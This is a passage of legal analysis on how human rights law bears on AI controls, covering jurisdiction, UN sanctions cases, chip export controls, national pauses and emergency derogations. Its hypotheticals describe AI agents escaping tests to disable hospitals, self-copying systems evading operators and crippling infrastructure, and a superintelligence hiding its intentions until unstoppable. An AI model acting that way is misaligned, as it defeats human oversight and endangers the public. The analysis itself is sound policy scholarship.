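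The Brazilian customer in Frankfurt can therefore complain about the German inspector just as a German customer could. The law is less clear when the chip is abroad too. Tzanou (2023) calls the judgment "laconic and largely undertheorised", and it gives little guidance on cases where the data and the officials are in different countries. If a chip in São Paulo sends usage records to an agency in Berlin, the customer can argue that officials examine her data in Germany. If the agency only switches the chip off, nobody in Germany examines any data. The court also recognises jurisdiction where a state's agents have physical power over a person or property abroad, but it developed that rule in cases about soldiers and police, and sending a signal to a chip may not count as physical power.

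A legislature can avoid the uncertainty by giving foreign customers the same right to complain as domestic ones.

The United States has long maintained that the ICCPR protects only people who are both in its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. On that reading, a customer in Nairobi has no claim under the ICCPR when American officials audit the records of her chips. The UN Human Rights Committee rejects this reading, and in 2014 it urged the United States to respect privacy in its surveillance regardless of a person's nationality or location.

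### People abroad whom a laboratory endangers

Six young people from Portugal complained to the European Court of Human Rights in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024) that European states were not cutting their greenhouse gas emissions fast enough. The court accepted that climate change is "of a truly existential nature for humankind" and that each state ultimately controls the emissions from its territory. It still held that the applicants were within the jurisdiction of Portugal alone, because a state must control the person, not just the person's interests. Otherwise, it reasoned, almost anyone harmed by climate change, anywhere in the world, could bring a case against any European state. The complaint against Portugal also failed, because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

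A Moroccan who feared a British AI laboratory would face the same obstacle, however great the danger. The obstacle hardly matters if the danger is human extinction, because people in Britain would also be at risk and one of them could bring the case. It matters more for smaller disasters, such as an AI agent that escapes from a test in London and disables a hospital in Casablanca.

The Moroccan's lawyer could try to argue that the climate case is different. The court observed that emissions come from basic activities such as farming and transport, and that the harm generally cannot be traced to specific installations. Investigators might be able to trace an attack to a specific laboratory. But the rule about control over the person was not limited to diffuse harm, and national courts apply it strictly. *When a nationality decision is beyond the Convention's reach* (Howarth, 2026) describes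 a woman in the United Arab Emirates who challenged sex discrimination in British nationality law. The English Court of Appeal held that refusing her a form of British nationality affected her interests but gave Britain no control over her.

Verfassungsblog's *States’ Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) argues that the climate ruling exposes a gap in protection. Other human rights bodies have partly closed it. Paragraph 63 of the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36 extends the right to life to people abroad if a state's "military or other activities" affect that right "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". According to Heyns and Shany, two members of the committee at the time, the paragraph adds further situations to the Strasbourg approach without rejecting it, including harm abroad from activity on the state's own territory. The committee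 has since relied on the paragraph to decide an individual complaint. In 2020 it also held Italy responsible for failing to protect migrants who drowned outside Italian waters, because Italy had received their distress calls and had a navy ship nearby.

General Comment No. 36 says elsewhere that "activities" include those of companies, which is important because most AI laboratories are private. A ruling under the African Charter, available from the human rights institute IHRDA, similarly requires states to regulate companies based in their territory whose activities foreseeably threaten lives abroad.

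The Inter-American Court of Human Rights takes the widest view. Its 2017 advisory opinion, OC-23/17, answered a request from Colombia, which was worried about large construction projects in the Caribbean. ASIL's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights’ Advisory Opinion on the Environment* notes that no human rights tribunal had considered cross-border environmental harm before. The court recognised jurisdiction where a state has effective control over the activities that cause the harm, as DIPublico, a legal website, explains. The state must also give the people affected access to its courts, whatever their nationality or residence, according to InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental law.

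A state that licenses AI laboratories and can close them has effective control over what they do, so the Casablanca hospital's patients would have a good claim under this approach. They would also have a reasonable one under paragraph 63. After the attack on Hugging Face, a government can foresee that agents may break out of a test, and disabling a hospital can lead directly to a death. A hostile takeover would be harder to call reasonably foreseeable, because experts disagree about whether it could happen.

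In practice, these broader rules do not reach the companies that matter most. The United States signed the American Convention on Human Rights in 1977 but never ratified it, and the Strasbourg court expressly declined to follow the Inter-American approach. The patients' own government may have a better chance than they do, because states owe one another a duty to prevent serious harm across borders. Morocco could therefore complain to Britain on its own behalf even if its citizens could not bring a case in Strasbourg.

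### Obeying an order from an international body

Suppose an international AI agency lists a laboratory as a violator and the Dutch government closes the laboratory. The government wants to tell the laboratory's staff that it had no choice. Courts have considered this defence mostly in cases about UN sanctions.

In 1992 a Turkish company, Bosphorus Airways, leased two aircraft from Yugoslavia's national airline. Ireland impounded one in Dublin the following year because a European Community regulation implementing UN sanctions required it. The company had done nothing wrong. In *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the company's property rights. The court presumes that a state respects the Convention when it merely carries out a legal duty of membership in an international organisation that protects human rights at least as well as the Convention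 does. A complainant can rebut the presumption by showing that the protection was "manifestly deficient" in their case. The European Community qualified largely because it had its own court, which had examined the airline's case.

A government carrying out the MIRI draft agreement probably could not use this defence. The draft gives a restricted researcher no right of appeal and a monitored customer no remedy, so its protection is not equivalent. It also leaves penalties and other details to governments, and the presumption does not cover choices a state makes for itself.

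*Nada v. Switzerland* (2012) shows that a government may have to protect individual rights even when it has little choice in how it applies international sanctions. Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. In 2001 a UN committee put him on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda. Switzerland then barred him from entering or crossing its territory, which confined him to the enclave for about six years. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation in 2005 for lack of evidence, but the government did not tell the UN committee until 2009. The Strasbourg court found that Switzerland had violated his right to private life by not using the little latitude it had to adapt the sanctions to his situation. He also had no effective way to get his name removed.

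*Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016) concerned an Iraqi whom the UN had listed as a finance chief of Saddam Hussein's intelligence services. The Security Council had ordered states to freeze and transfer the assets of such people. Switzerland's highest court checked only that his name was on the list. By fifteen votes to two, the European Court of Human Rights found that this violated his right to a fair hearing. The Security Council's resolution did not expressly forbid judicial review, so the Swiss judges should have made sure that the listing was not arbitrary.

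The UN Human Rights Committee reached a similar result in *Sayadi and Vinck v. Belgium* (2008). Shortly after opening a criminal investigation into a married couple who ran a charity, Belgium gave their names to the UN for its sanctions list. The investigation ended without charges, and Belgium asked the UN to remove the couple, but it could not remove them on its own. The committee held Belgium responsible for violating their freedom of movement and privacy because it had proposed their names, even though the UN had made the decision to list them.

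All three sanctions regimes rested on the UN Charter, and under article 103 duties under the Charter prevail over duties under other treaties. An ordinary AI treaty would not have this priority, so a government that obeyed one would have a weaker excuse than Switzerland had, unless the Security Council adopted the controls in a binding resolution.

### What an international AI agency would have to provide

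An agency has to give reasons for its decisions if it wants governments to carry them out without losing in court. The reasons need to be specific enough for a laboratory to answer. For example, the agency could state that the laboratory's power use in March was four times what its declared work required, rather than only that it was "suspected of advancing superintelligence". If the evidence came from an informant or an intelligence service, the agency could give the laboratory a summary and show the rest to an independent reviewer.

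That reviewer must not answer to the states that made the accusation. Under the MIRI draft, a review panel that the US-Chinese Executive Council could overrule would not help a laboratory that either country had accused. The UN Ombudsperson for the sanctions list of people and groups linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State is a partial model. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep it or the committee refers the case to the Security Council. So one government can no longer keep a person listed just by withholding its consent.

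The reviewer also needs the power to provide a remedy, such as cancelling the decision, restoring access to chips or awarding compensation. The review needs to be quick as well, because six years of it would ruin most AI companies even if they won. An agency could still act at once in an emergency, as long as the review followed within days.

National courts should keep a role too. In the Iraqi case, the Swiss judges only had to decide whether the listing was arbitrary, not whether the UN's sanctions policy was wise. A Dutch judge could review an AI agency's order in the same way. The treaty should expressly allow this, since states may otherwise dispute whether national review breaches it. A government that suspects one of its own researchers should collect evidence before it sends her name abroad, because Belgium found it hard to withdraw a name after submitting it.

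### Whether a pause in one country achieves anything

A restriction has to help achieve its purpose, and an AI company will argue that stopping one country's laboratories achieves nothing if those elsewhere continue. Scher and colleagues partly agree, estimating that a pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country. These are rough estimates from 2025, and a government relying on such estimates would need newer ones.

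Courts have mostly rejected the same argument about greenhouse gases. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that American limits on car emissions would slow the growth of global emissions whatever other countries did. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least a quarter from their 1990 level by the end of 2020, although the country produces only a small share of global emissions. The European Court of Human Rights stated in the Portuguese case, as in the Swiss one, that each state has its own share of responsibility, regardless of what other states do.

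These rulings help a government that wants to defend a partial measure, but less than they seem to. The courts told states they could not use other countries' inaction as an excuse for their own. A state that restricts a researcher has to show that its measure does enough good to justify the harm to her.

Superintelligence also differs from climate change in how much one country can achieve alone. Every tonne of carbon dioxide left in the ground makes the planet slightly cooler than it would have been. But if superintelligence would kill everyone, and a Chinese company builds it six months after an American company would have, the American pause has saved nobody unless someone used the six months well. AI misuse and accidents are more like emissions, because each unsafe laboratory adds to the danger. If the United States requires its laboratories to isolate the AI agents they test, those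 agents will attack fewer hospitals whether or not China does the same.

Whether a national restriction is suitable therefore depends on its declared purpose. If the purpose is to prevent superintelligence permanently, a pause in one country probably fails at this step. It has a better chance if the purpose is to gain time for something specific, such as finishing a method of verifying foreign data centres or negotiating a treaty. Six months might be enough to finish the method but would probably be too short to negotiate a treaty. Supporters can add that a pause would also slow foreign companies, because they learn from American models. Opponents can answer that it would let less cautious developers take the lead, which would make the danger worse. A government should have evidence on both points before it orders a pause.

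Even a suitable pause may be disproportionate, because it places the full burden of a halt on one country's researchers for a fraction of the benefit. A legislature could reduce this problem by making the strictest measures conditional. For example, a law could require secure testing immediately but ban large training runs only once the other leading country had adopted the same limit and let inspectors verify compliance. The ban would lapse if the other country withdrew.

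### The treaties that the United States and China have not joined

The two countries whose agreement matters most for an AI halt have accepted different human rights treaties. The table includes the Netherlands for comparison.

| | United States | China | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR | Ratified 1992 | Signed 1998, not ratified | Ratified 1978 |
| Individual complaints under the ICCPR | No | No | Yes |
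| ICESCR | Signed 1977, not ratified | Ratified 2001 | Ratified 1978 |
| European Convention | Not eligible | Not eligible | Ratified 1954 |

An American scientist whose government forbids her to publish can rely on only one of the two covenants, the ICCPR, and a Chinese scientist only on the ICESCR. Neither can take the complaint to an international body. The American cannot base her case on the ICCPR in a US court either, because the United States declared when it ratified the treaty that its main provisions are not directly enforceable there. She would have to rely on the US Constitution, which protects speech strongly. China has signed but not ratified the ICCPR, so it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but that duty is too vague to help a particular researcher.

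UN committees can still question each country about the covenant it has ratified. The United States has accepted article 41 of the ICCPR, so another state could bring a complaint against it, but no state has ever used that procedure, and it can lead only to conciliation. Publicity also has limits, since the United States stayed away when the UN Human Rights Council was due to review its record in November 2025.

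A joint AI regime run by these two countries could therefore restrict researchers in both without either government having to answer to a human rights court. European members would still have to answer to the European Court of Human Rights. If Dutch police closed a laboratory on the regime's instructions, the staff could bring a case there, and a ruling in their favour might force the Netherlands to choose between the AI treaty and the European Convention.

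The simplest solution is to write the protections into the AI treaty, because they would then bind every party, whatever else it had ratified. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides some precedent by allowing a state facing a challenge inspection to take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property when it decides how much access to give. An AI treaty could go further and give researchers and customers their own right to a hearing. China and the United States might both resist such a right, but its main benefit to them would be cooperation from European governments that cannot lawfully enforce the treaty without it.

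### Chip export controls

The most important cross-border control already in force is the American licensing system for exports of advanced AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of these chips and the equipment for making them. A year later it tightened the limits and extended the licensing requirement to about forty more countries, including Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The Netherlands requires licences to export advanced chipmaking machines.

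These controls have some effect, but less than a complete barrier would. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. DeepSeek still had to work with weaker connections between its chips than its American rivals had. A court that asks only whether a measure contributes to its purpose would probably accept this limited effect.

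The purpose of US chip export controls has become harder to identify. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is more powerful than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Vetting the customers may reduce the danger, but because the payment does not, a company that challenged the remaining restrictions could argue that the government was treating them as a source of revenue.

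Export controls target governments and companies, but they also affect scientists in countries under no suspicion. A January 2025 Biden administration rule would have limited most countries, including Switzerland and Poland, to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips each through 2027, with higher limits for companies that met security conditions. It exempted orders of up to about 1,700 such chips a year from the limit, which would have protected nearly all university projects. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, but the exemption is still worth copying because a small order poses little danger and may be all that a research group can afford.

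A scientist in Kazakhstan who loses her research because she cannot get chips has almost nowhere to complain. Article 19 of the ICCPR protects the freedom to seek information "regardless of frontiers", but the United States denies that it owes the treaty's duties to people abroad, and the broad rule in paragraph 63 covers only the right to life. The UN committee on economic and social rights said in 1997 that states imposing sanctions must consider the rights of the people affected, but the United States has not ratified the treaty that the committee interprets. A European licensing authority would probably not have jurisdiction over her either. The Strasbourg court held that Belgium had no jurisdiction over a Syrian family who applied for visas in Beirut and were refused, and refusing an export licence seems no different. The Dutch company that makes the machines could still complain about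 its lost sales.

A government can still take those scientists into account when it writes the rules. It could decide applications from universities within a fixed time, give reasons for a refusal and let the foreign buyer ask for a review. It could also offer researchers abroad the use of chips in monitored data centres instead of the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues suggest access to AI infrastructure as a reward for countries that join their agreement, but a scientist cannot make her government sign a treaty, so it would be fairer to offer access to vetted individuals in any country. If the data centre were in Europe, the scientist would also have a stronger legal position, because officials who opened her files there would be interfering with her privacy on European soil. She could then complain to the European Court of Human Rights from Kazakhstan.

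## Deciding whether a state of emergency could be declared

A government that cannot justify an AI control under the ordinary rules may consider derogating from some human rights obligations. Derogation is most useful for rights that leave little room for balancing. For example, article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists the only grounds on which a state may detain people, and the European Court of Human Rights does not let governments add to them by weighing security against liberty. If the police wanted to hold an engineer for three weeks without charge because she might help a dangerous model escape, the government would almost certainly have to derogate. It might also consider derogating to search thousands of buildings without a judge's approval, or to stop all publication on AI until it understood what had gone wrong.

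Declaring a national emergency under domestic law is not the same as derogating from a human rights treaty. American presidents have declared dozens of national emergencies, mostly to impose economic sanctions, without derogating from the ICCPR.

Not every treaty allows derogation. The ICESCR has no derogation clause, so China, which has ratified it, may restrict scientific research in an emergency only under the same conditions as in ordinary times. The same is true of the Netherlands. It could not avoid its ICESCR duties by derogating from the ICCPR, because article 4 of the ICCPR forbids emergency measures that conflict with a state's other international obligations.

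### Ordinary limitations come first

The UN Human Rights Committee, like Siracusa Principle 53, puts ordinary limitations on rights before emergency measures. In General Comment No. 29 (2001), it says that not every catastrophe threatens the life of the nation. It considers ordinary restrictions on movement and assembly "generally sufficient" even during a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident. The same presumption would apply to an accident at an AI laboratory.

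Principle 53 refers to the measures that the ICCPR permits, whether or not national law already provides for them. A government without an AI statute therefore cannot derogate merely because its parliament never passed one. It could argue that there was no time to legislate, but parliaments can act quickly in a crisis. In March 2020, the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act six days after the government introduced it.

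A government that derogates can still rely on the ordinary rules. States usually declare that their measures "may" involve a derogation, which does not concede that one is needed. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), the court first examines whether the ordinary rules justify a measure and considers the derogation only if they do not.

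### The procedure

Article 4 of the ICCPR and article 15 of the European Convention have a common origin and set similar conditions. The Siracusa Principles, in the UN Economic and Social Council's text, add much of the detail.

1. **Proclamation.** The ICCPR requires an official proclamation, and national law should lay down the procedure in advance. Article 15 does not mention one, but the Strasbourg court has accepted a minister's statement to parliament as in keeping with the ICCPR's requirement.
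2. **Notification.** The state must immediately tell the other parties to the ICCPR, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it is derogating from and why. Under the European Convention, it informs the Secretary General of the Council of Europe.
3. **Strict necessity.** The state must justify each measure separately, including how long it lasts and where it applies. A valid emergency does not validate everything a government does during it.
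4. **Non-discrimination.** Article 4 forbids discrimination solely on the ground of "race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin", as Media Defence's *The Derogation Process under International Law* quotes it. Nationality is not on this list, but unjustified discrimination against foreigners can still make a measure disproportionate.
5. **Review.** The legislature should review the need for the measures promptly and at regular intervals, and people affected by them must have an effective remedy.
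6. **Termination.** The state must end the derogation as soon as it can, announce that it has done so and restore all rights in full. It should also compensate people who suffered injustice.

The reasons a government gives in its notification limit what it can do later. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015 and told the Council of Europe that the aim was to prevent more attacks. It used its emergency powers to issue orders confining two men who it feared would join violent protests at the Paris climate summit. In *Domenjoud v. France* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that the government had not convincingly linked one of these orders to the fight against terrorism, so the derogation did not cover it, according to the court's *Guide sur l’article 15 de la Convention européenne des droits de l’homme* (2025). By the same reasoning, a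 government that derogated because of an escaped AI system could not use its emergency powers against people blockading a data centre.

### Rights that no emergency suspends

Both treaties list rights from which a state may never derogate. Conte (2010), in *Limiting Rights Under International Law*, notes that the European list is shorter.

| Right | ICCPR | European Convention | What it would rule out in an AI emergency |
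|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes | Yes, except for deaths from lawful acts of war | Shutting down computers that keep patients alive, with no other way to treat them |
| Freedom from torture and inhuman treatment | Yes | Yes | Hurting an engineer to obtain a shutdown code |
| Freedom from slavery and servitude | Yes | Yes | Holding engineers in servitude, though both treaties allow compulsory work in an emergency |
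| No retroactive criminal law | Yes | Yes | Punishing a training run that was legal at the time |
| No imprisonment for being unable to fulfil a contract | Yes | Not listed | Jailing the owner of a cloud company that cannot supply the computing it promised |
| Recognition as a person before the law | Yes | Not listed | Treating a suspect as having no legal standing |
| Freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Yes | Not listed | Forcing a researcher to renounce her beliefs about AI |

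The gaps in the European list matter less because article 15 also forbids measures that conflict with a state's other treaties, including the ICCPR. Freedom of opinion is on neither list, but the UN Human Rights Committee holds that suspending it can never be necessary.

The ban on torture applies even when human extinction is at stake. Under Siracusa Principle 58, states may not suspend the ICCPR's non-derogable rights, which include freedom from torture, "even for the asserted purpose of preserving the life of the nation". If an engineer were the only person who knew how to stop an AI system that was killing people, the state could order her to help and punish her for refusing, but it could not torture her.

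Some other protections still apply in an emergency. General Comment No. 29 rules out secret detention, preserves the presumption of innocence and lets only a court convict someone of a crime. A detainee must be able to ask a court whether her detention is lawful, so the engineer whom the police want to hold for three weeks would keep that right. Siracusa Principle 70 forbids detaining anyone indefinitely, or for more than a few days without contact with family, a friend or a lawyer.

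### How close the danger has to be

The requirement that a danger be imminent comes mainly from European cases and the Siracusa Principles. Neither the two treaty articles nor General Comment No. 29 use the word "imminent". Principle 39 allows derogation only when there is "actual or imminent danger" that affects the whole population and threatens people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic functioning of institutions that protect rights. Principle 54 adds that a state may not impose a measure merely because of "an apprehension of potential danger". Read literally, these principles would prevent a government from derogating because of a catastrophe that experts expect in five years.

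The Strasbourg court first interpreted article 15 in *Lawless v. Ireland (No. 3)* (1961). Ireland had detained Gerard Lawless, whom it suspected of working with the Irish Republican Army, for five months in 1957 without bringing him before a judge. The court defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens "the organised life of the community". The French text of the judgment, unlike the English, also requires the danger to be imminent.

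The court accepted that Ireland faced such an emergency even though its public institutions were working more or less normally. A secret army was operating from its territory, attacks had been increasing since the autumn of 1956, and a fatal ambush in early July showed how serious the danger was. Ordinary courts could not cope, partly because witnesses were afraid. The court also relied on safeguards against abuse. Parliament could cancel the detention powers at any time, a commission that included two judges could order a detainee's release, and the government had promised to free anyone who undertook to obey the law.

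In the Greek case, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained about the colonels who had seized power in Greece in 1967. In its 1969 report, the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined complaints before the court did, required an emergency to be actual or imminent, to affect the whole nation, to threaten the continuation of organised life, and to be so exceptional that normal restrictions were "plainly inadequate". It found that Greece had faced no such emergency.

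Britain derogated in late 2001 to detain foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport because they might be tortured abroad. Al-Qaeda had attacked the United States but not Britain, and no other member of the Council of Europe had derogated in response. In the *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), eleven detainees argued that an "inchoate fear" of an attack was not enough. The Strasbourg court disagreed. It thought the British authorities could reasonably regard an attack as imminent because one might come "without warning at any time", and said a state need not "wait for disaster to strike". It also mentioned the London bombings of July 2005, although it judged the emergency mainly on what the government had known in 2001.

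Nine of the detainees still won, because the law allowed only foreigners to be detained even though British citizens also posed a threat. The court agreed with Britain's highest court that this made the measures discriminatory and disproportionate. A government that detained only the Chinese staff of an AI laboratory would have the same problem if its evidence of danger applied equally to their colleagues.

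### Reconciling the cases with the Siracusa Principles

The two standards are compatible if "imminent" means that the danger could materialize at any time, even if nobody knows the date. Britain had evidence that a group with the ability and intention to kill large numbers of people was planning attacks, and a special tribunal had examined that evidence, including the secret part. This was more than an apprehension of potential danger. The IRA in 1957 was an even clearer case because it was already killing people.

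The Siracusa Principles and the European Court of Human Rights differ in close cases. Judges who followed Principle 54 strictly might have asked Britain for evidence of a particular plot, whereas the court gave the government a wide margin of appreciation. Principle 57 states only that a government's own assessment cannot be conclusive.

For a European government, *A. and Others* has the most legal weight because the court's Grand Chamber decided it. The Greek report comes from a body that no longer exists, but the court still cites its criteria. Under the ICCPR, General Comment No. 29 has the most authority, although it does not specifically address imminence. The Siracusa Principles are the most precise but are not binding. A government outside Europe could cite *A. and Others* only as persuasive authority.

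Supporters of a halt to AI development would probably rely on the words "without warning". They fear that a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until nobody could stop it, so the last chance to act might come before anyone sees an attack. On this argument, a state should measure imminence from the last moment when it can still prevent the disaster.

The argument has some force, but it could apply to almost any catastrophe that people fear. Al-Qaeda existed in 2001 and had just killed nearly 3,000 people, whereas nobody has built a superintelligent system. A government can watch the data centres where a company might train one, and can order the company to stop under ordinary law. To rely on this argument, the state would need evidence about a particular system or project and an explanation of why such an order would come too late.

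### What governments did about Covid-19

The COVID-19 pandemic was a danger that plainly affected everyone, but states differed on whether to derogate from human rights treaties. In the spring of 2020, ten of the 47 states then in the Council of Europe derogated from the European Convention: Albania, Armenia, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia, Moldova, North Macedonia, Romania, San Marino and Serbia. Many Latin American countries notified derogations from the ICCPR. Italy, Spain, France, Germany and Britain did not derogate, although Italy and Spain had among the most deaths early on. The difference seems to have more to do with national legal traditions than with the severity of the outbreak.

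Lawyers disagreed about whether states should derogate. The academic blog Strasbourg Observers polled its readers on the question in April 2020, and the vote was close. Supporters feared that without derogation, courts would stretch the ordinary rules to allow lockdowns, and that the weaker rules would remain after the pandemic. Opponents thought that the ordinary rules already allowed strict health measures and that derogation would encourage authoritarian governments.

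In a statement the same month, the UN Human Rights Committee complained that some states had taken emergency measures without notifying anyone, and told states not to derogate if they could protect public health through ordinary restrictions.

The Strasbourg court has said little about whether the Covid derogations were valid. In *Terheş v. Romania* (2021), a member of the European Parliament complained about a 52-day lockdown that let him leave home only for permitted purposes. Romania had derogated from freedom of movement, but he relied only on the right to liberty. The court held that the lockdown was not a deprivation of liberty, so it did not need to examine the derogation.

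Switzerland banned public gatherings in March 2020 without derogating. A Geneva trade union association, CGAS, had to give up its May Day demonstration and complained to the Strasbourg court. In March 2022 a chamber found, by four votes to three, that Switzerland had violated freedom of assembly. The ban had covered all public events for two and a half months, with criminal penalties, and the Swiss courts had not properly reviewed it. The chamber pointed out that, without a derogation, Switzerland had to comply with the ordinary rules in full.

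The Grand Chamber took over the case and in November 2023 declared the complaint inadmissible because CGAS had withdrawn its request for permission to demonstrate, and so had not given the Swiss courts a chance to decide. This left no final ruling on whether a country could impose such a ban without derogating.

The pandemic suggests that governments could do much to control AI through ordinary limitations on rights, without derogating. Wealthy democracies closed schools, shops and borders this way, and a ban on large training runs would affect far fewer people. But Switzerland nearly lost its case, mainly because its pandemic ban was so broad and no court had examined it closely.

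### Expert warnings and no incident

No court has ruled on a derogation made because of AI, so any assessment has to rely on analogy. Suppose hundreds of leading researchers warn that the next generation of models could kill everyone, but no model has yet caused serious harm or been shown to be capable of it. The government wants to stop all advanced AI research and detain anyone who continues it.

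The state has no arguable case for derogation here, even for a short time. The warnings may justify inspections, reporting duties and perhaps a pause in the largest training runs, but they are close to a textbook example of an apprehension of potential danger, which is not enough for derogation. The state also cannot show that ordinary measures are inadequate, because it has not tried them.

A more specific warning would be a stronger reason to act. For example, a laboratory's own engineers might report that a training run due to start on Monday will probably produce a system they cannot contain. The danger would be much closer, but an order to that laboratory under ordinary law should be enough to prevent it. If no law allowed such an order, parliament could legislate over the weekend.

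### A dangerous model held by one company

Suppose independent tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, and the only copy of its weights is on one company's servers. The danger is real and could affect the whole population, but the government knows where the weights are. It can forbid their release, station inspectors at the data centre and require the company to switch the model off. Such orders can take effect within a day, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed.

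Derogation would therefore probably be unlawful as long as the company cooperated and its security held. A government could arguably derogate if thieves had broken in and were copying the model's weights, or if the company's managers threatened to publish them. Police might then need to search many homes within hours, or detain employees before they had enough evidence for an ordinary arrest.

A derogation of this kind should last days or at most a few weeks. The emergency would end once the police had secured every copy of the weights. If the thieves published the weights, holding the employees would no longer prevent anything, and the government would need measures aimed at people trying to make the virus. Most such measures, including checks on orders of synthetic DNA, do not require a derogation.

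### An AI system spreading outside its operator's control

The danger is actual if a system is copying itself from one computer to another and its operator cannot stop it. That meets the imminence requirement but does not establish a threat to the life of the nation. The attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified as an emergency, because it did not threaten the organised life of any country. A system that only used stolen computing power to send spam would not qualify either.

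The case for derogation is strong if the system has disabled hospitals, payments and electricity across much of the country and keeps returning after engineers remove it. The state might have to disconnect whole regions from the internet, enter homes to wipe infected machines, and stop people from publishing copies of the system. Ordinary limitations on rights would allow some of these measures, since protecting life is a permitted aim and judges can approve urgent searches by telephone. But if the police had to enter 200,000 homes in a week, judges could not consider each search properly, and the government could reasonably argue that ordinary safeguards were unworkable.

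A derogation covers only the territory the state specifies. In *Sakık and Others v. Turkey* (1997), the Strasbourg court refused to apply a derogation for south-eastern Turkey to detentions in Ankara. A British derogation would not cover computers in Ireland, so each affected country would have to decide whether to derogate. Britain could not rely on its own emergency to justify its officials wiping machines abroad.

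The treaties do not set a maximum length for a state of emergency. An initial 30 days, renewable by parliament, would be reasonable while the system was still disrupting essential services. The government should decide early what would count as the end of the emergency, because it may never be possible to prove that the last copy has gone. It could end the emergency once hospitals and banks had worked normally for a month, and leave any remaining copies to ordinary police work. The Strasbourg court applies the strict necessity test more stringently as a danger declines, so measures that were lawful in the first week might be unlawful by the tenth.

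### Whether an emergency can last for decades

General Comment No. 29 requires derogations to be "exceptional and temporary" and to have a return to normal as their main objective. MIRI's proposed halt might last for decades, so it fits this description badly.

The best reply to the objection that an emergency must be temporary comes from terrorism cases. In *A. and Others*, the Strasbourg court observed that it had never explicitly required this. Britain had derogations in force over Northern Ireland for most of the three decades to 2001, and the court repeatedly accepted that an emergency existed. The UN Human Rights Committee called the emergency powers there "excessive" in 1995, but the Strasbourg court later held that this criticism did not show that Britain had breached the ICCPR.

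Those precedents support a long emergency, but not decades of emergency restrictions on AI research. In Northern Ireland, bombings and shootings repeatedly showed that the danger continued. A successful halt to AI development would produce no such evidence, because it would prevent the dangerous systems from existing. Supporters could argue that the halt would still be needed, since it would be the reason no harm had occurred. But if inspectors and limits on chips can contain the danger year after year, the state could adopt those measures under ordinary law.

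The powers also differed in scope. The British derogation that the court upheld in 1993 let the police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without bringing them before a judge, while the MIRI draft would restrict a whole field of science. The halt could also last longer than a scientist's career, and the longer a restriction lasts, the harder it is to call exceptional.

A derogation works better as a temporary measure until ordinary legislation is in place. If a system had just brought down the power grid, a government might use emergency powers to stop all large training runs for 60 days while parliament passed a law that required independent approval of inspections, gave a right of appeal and set an expiry date. If the halt still seemed necessary after 60 days, the government would have to justify it under that law.
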